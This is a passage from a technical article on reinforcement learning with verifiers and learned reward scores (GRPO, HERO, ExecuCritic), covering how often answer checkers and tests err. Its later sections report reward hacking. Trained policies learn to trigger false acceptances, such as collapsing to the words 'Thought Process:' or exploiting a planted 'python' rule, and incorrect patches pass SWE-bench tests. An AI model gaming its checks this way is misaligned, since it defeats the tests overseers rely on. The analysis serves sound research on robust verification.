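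These gains rely on a scorer that already ranks mathematics well. In groups with both accepted and rejected responses, AceMath-7B-RM had a median AUC of 0.92 against the checker's verdicts. A chat reward model that performs close to chance on code would add much less. HERO also has to run this reward model, which is larger than the policy being trained, on all eight responses to every problem.

### When every response passes or every response fails

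GRPO gets no training signal from a verifier alone if all the responses to a problem get the same result, but a learned score can still distinguish between them.

If all the candidate programs fail their tests, the learned score can still rank the one closest to working first. Zhu and colleagues explained CodeScaler's lead over unit tests this way. An answer checker may also reject a correct answer because of its format, and the learned score can then favour that answer over the others.

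HERO's results suggest that most of the benefit comes from grading failed responses. Doing this while giving every accepted response the same reward raised accuracy from 59.4% to 61.4% on the easy-to-check tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on the hard-to-check ones. When training used only hard-to-check problems, the answer checker alone left the policy at 47.4%, slightly below its 48.2% before reinforcement learning, while the reward model alone raised it to 55.1%. HERO reached 56.8%, only a little higher, probably because the checker rejected most responses and the learned score determined nearly all of the ranking.

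That also exposes the policy to the learned score's errors. When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps. But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and to almost zero by step 150. The 55.1% for this kind of training was presumably measured before accuracy collapsed.

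If every response passes, training can still reward style. In the earlier GRPO example with eight correct counting functions, the four with comments scored 0.1 points higher than the four without. HERO gives the commented functions 1.05 and the others 0.95, and GRPO turns this gap into advantages of +1 and −1. The Qwen2.5-Math rule gives the same advantages, so under either method the policy learns to add comments as strongly as it would without a verifier.

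HERO's narrow range doesn't prevent this because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits this division. With Dr. GRPO, the advantages for the counting functions would be only +0.05 and −0.05, about a tenth of those in a group with both correct and incorrect responses. The survey also describes DAPO, which discards groups in which all rewards are equal.

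Yang and colleagues reduced the chance that all samples in a group would pass or all would fail by keeping only training problems for which between two and five of eight trial solutions were correct. If a policy solves a problem on a quarter of its attempts, all 32 samples fail in only about one in 10,000 groups. But once training raises the success rate to 95%, all 32 samples pass in about 19% of groups, and only the learned score determines the update in those groups.

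HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely. This raised accuracy from 60.8% to 62.0% on the easy-to-check tests and from 69.4% to 73.2% on a hard-to-check set of 250 problems. But with a chat reward model, a wide spread might reflect differences in presentation, and the weighting would then amplify their effect.

### Using a critic to decide what to run

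Tests can be slow for large software projects, where each run may install packages and execute many files. In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) train a programmer model and a critic model together so that fewer programs need to be run. Both start from the same language model, Qwen3-8B in the main experiment, and each has its own small set of trainable weights. For each prompt, the programmer writes eight programs, and a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code) tests them. The critic writes a short diagnosis and estimates the probability that each program passes. It then learns from the sandbox's verdicts and the types of failure.

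The critic also changes the programmer's advantages:

new advantage = A + αρS

A is the ordinary GRPO advantage computed from the test results, and S is the same quantity computed from the critic's probabilities. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between those probabilities and the test results in that group, and α is 0.5.

Suppose the critic gives probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.3 to responses A, B, C and D, ranking them in the same order as the reward model did. The test results are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so ρ is −0.45. The new advantages are +0.86, +1.28, −1.28 and −0.86. Because the correlation is negative, the formula reverses the influence of the critic's scores, and C, the wrong program with the highest score, receives the largest penalty. If all the programs pass or all fail, the correlation is undefined, so the formula cannot use the critic's scores to tell them apart.

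After training, the programmer writes eight candidates and the critic ranks them. The sandbox runs the top three. If none passes, the programmer receives the critic's comments on the best-ranked failure and tries again, for up to three rounds. The table shows average accuracy on six programming benchmarks at fixed limits on sandbox runs.

| Method | 2 runs | 4 runs | 8 runs | 16 runs | 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
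| ExecuCritic | 45.8% | 47.2% | 48.3% | 48.5% | 48.7% |
| Programmer trained on tests, no critic | 43.2% | 44.1% | 44.9% | 44.9% | 45.0% |
| Supervised programmer, trained critic ranks | 41.5% | 42.2% | 42.5% | 43.0% | 43.2% |
| Untrained programmer, run the samples | 40.9% | 42.6% | 44.3% | 45.0% | 45.4% |

ExecuCritic did better with two runs than the programmer trained only on tests did with 24. The critic's ranking alone does not explain this, because the supervised programmer (trained on example solutions without reinforcement learning) gained little from it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, ExecuCritic solved 18.3%, while the programmer trained only on tests solved 14.6%. ExecuCritic needed 10.7 sandbox runs per solved task, compared with 18.6 for the other programmer.

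In other versions with eight runs, accuracy was 45.2% when the critic had no effect on the advantages and 46.0% when its scores counted fully regardless of the correlation. Replacing the written diagnosis with a scalar reward model gave 46.5%, so a plain score provided less than half of the critic's benefit.

The critic reduces the number of sandbox runs, but it writes a diagnosis before each verdict, so ranking eight programs requires generating eight short texts. This is worthwhile if a test run takes a minute but may not be for a function that runs in milliseconds.

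Some of the measurements also need confirmation. Cao and He define the sandbox as running the hidden tests but do not clearly separate them from the tests available when the system chooses a program. If the system is graded on the same tests it used to choose its answer, extra attempts raise accuracy in a way that isn't possible in normal use. The critic's reported AUC of 0.728 and rank correlation of 0.71 can't both describe the same pooled data, because that AUC limits the correlation to about 0.4 if no scores are tied. The paper also reports the same AUC values for a different task, choosing reliable tests.

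### How often the checks are wrong

All these combinations depend on the verifier, and a wrong verdict can do more damage than a poor learned score. If the only test for the counting functions is [2, 5, 20], the buggy commented function passes. The gating rules then treat it as correct, and a chat reward model that gives higher scores to commented code ranks it first. Training then makes the bug more common, even though the gating rules were followed.

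When answer checkers make mistakes, they usually reject correct answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which at least 99% of the mathematical answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers rejected 7–14% of correct answers on average. In another study, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the answer key. *Tulu 3* reports that looking for the final answer in three different ways sometimes raised MATH scores by up to 10 points.

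The table compares several verifiers. The HardVerify-Math figures come from Tao and colleagues, who tested 750 responses to 250 problems whose answers are hard to check. The MATH-500 figures come from the survey. The last column is 100% minus both error rates.

| Verifier | Test | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Difference in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 89.6% |
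| Language model | MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% | 50.2% |
| Strictest rule-based checker | HardVerify-Math | 89.9% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| Best rule-based checker | HardVerify-Math | 31.6% | 0.0% | 68.4% |
| Language model trained to verify | HardVerify-Math | 50.5% | 6.3% | 43.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, cut-off at 3 | HardVerify-Math | 15.8% | 33.5% | 50.7% |

The reward model rejected fewer correct answers than any other verifier on HardVerify-Math, but it accepted a third of the wrong ones. That makes it more useful for ranking rejected answers than for deciding which answers to accept.

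Tests more often err by accepting wrong code. One study in the survey found that the original MBPP tests accepted 15.3% of programs that an extended set rejected. On inspection, only about half of these programs were wrong, so the extended set also rejected correct programs. In another study, an automated attacker found known-incorrect patches that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Additional tests written by language models can instead reject correct code. In one set, 61.9% were faulty and rejected the reference patch.

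### Random errors and errors a policy can exploit

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain how error rates affect training. Suppose a verifier accepts a wrong response with probability f and rejects a correct one with probability m. A correct response then earns an average reward of 1 − m and a wrong one earns f, so the difference is:

J = 1 − m − f

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. If J is positive, the policy improves, though more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the policy gets no learning signal, and if J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Experiments with artificial noise in coding tasks found the same boundary at J = 0. The last column of the table shows J as a percentage.

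This calculation assumes that errors are unrelated to how a response looks. Under that assumption, policies can tolerate considerable noise. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) found that with up to 30% wrong labels, most test results stayed close to those with clean labels, though some models were more sensitive. The survey reports that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without noise, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

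*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reaches a less reassuring conclusion. It separates two sources of error, wrong reference answers and faulty comparisons with the reference. The researchers rechecked the labels they had deliberately made wrong to make sure none were accidentally correct. According to Gupta and Joshi, 16.4% of the first set were correct, so studies that skip this check may underestimate the damage from wrong labels.

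A policy can perform much worse if it learns to trigger false acceptances. In a controlled experiment from the survey, a checker that wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python" reduced accuracy on arithmetic tasks from 85.6% to 0.6%. Language-model verifiers have similar weaknesses that nobody planted. Llama 3 70B accepted an average of 80.6% of responses that contained only a single symbol or a stock opening, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. When researchers trained a policy against a vulnerable judge, 94.3% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

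Adding a learned score does not fix a verifier that accepts wrong responses. Under the Qwen2.5-Math rule or HERO, a falsely accepted response still outranks every rejected one, however low its learned score. A high learned score can make the problem worse if the policy also learns the wording that the reward model prefers. In one study in the survey, a policy trained on a process reward model lost 43% of its reward gain when researchers rephrased its responses.

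A verifier's error rate can also change as the policy improves. The survey cites a verifier that, without reference answers, caught 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's. A developer who measures a verifier only before training can therefore overestimate how many errors it will catch later.
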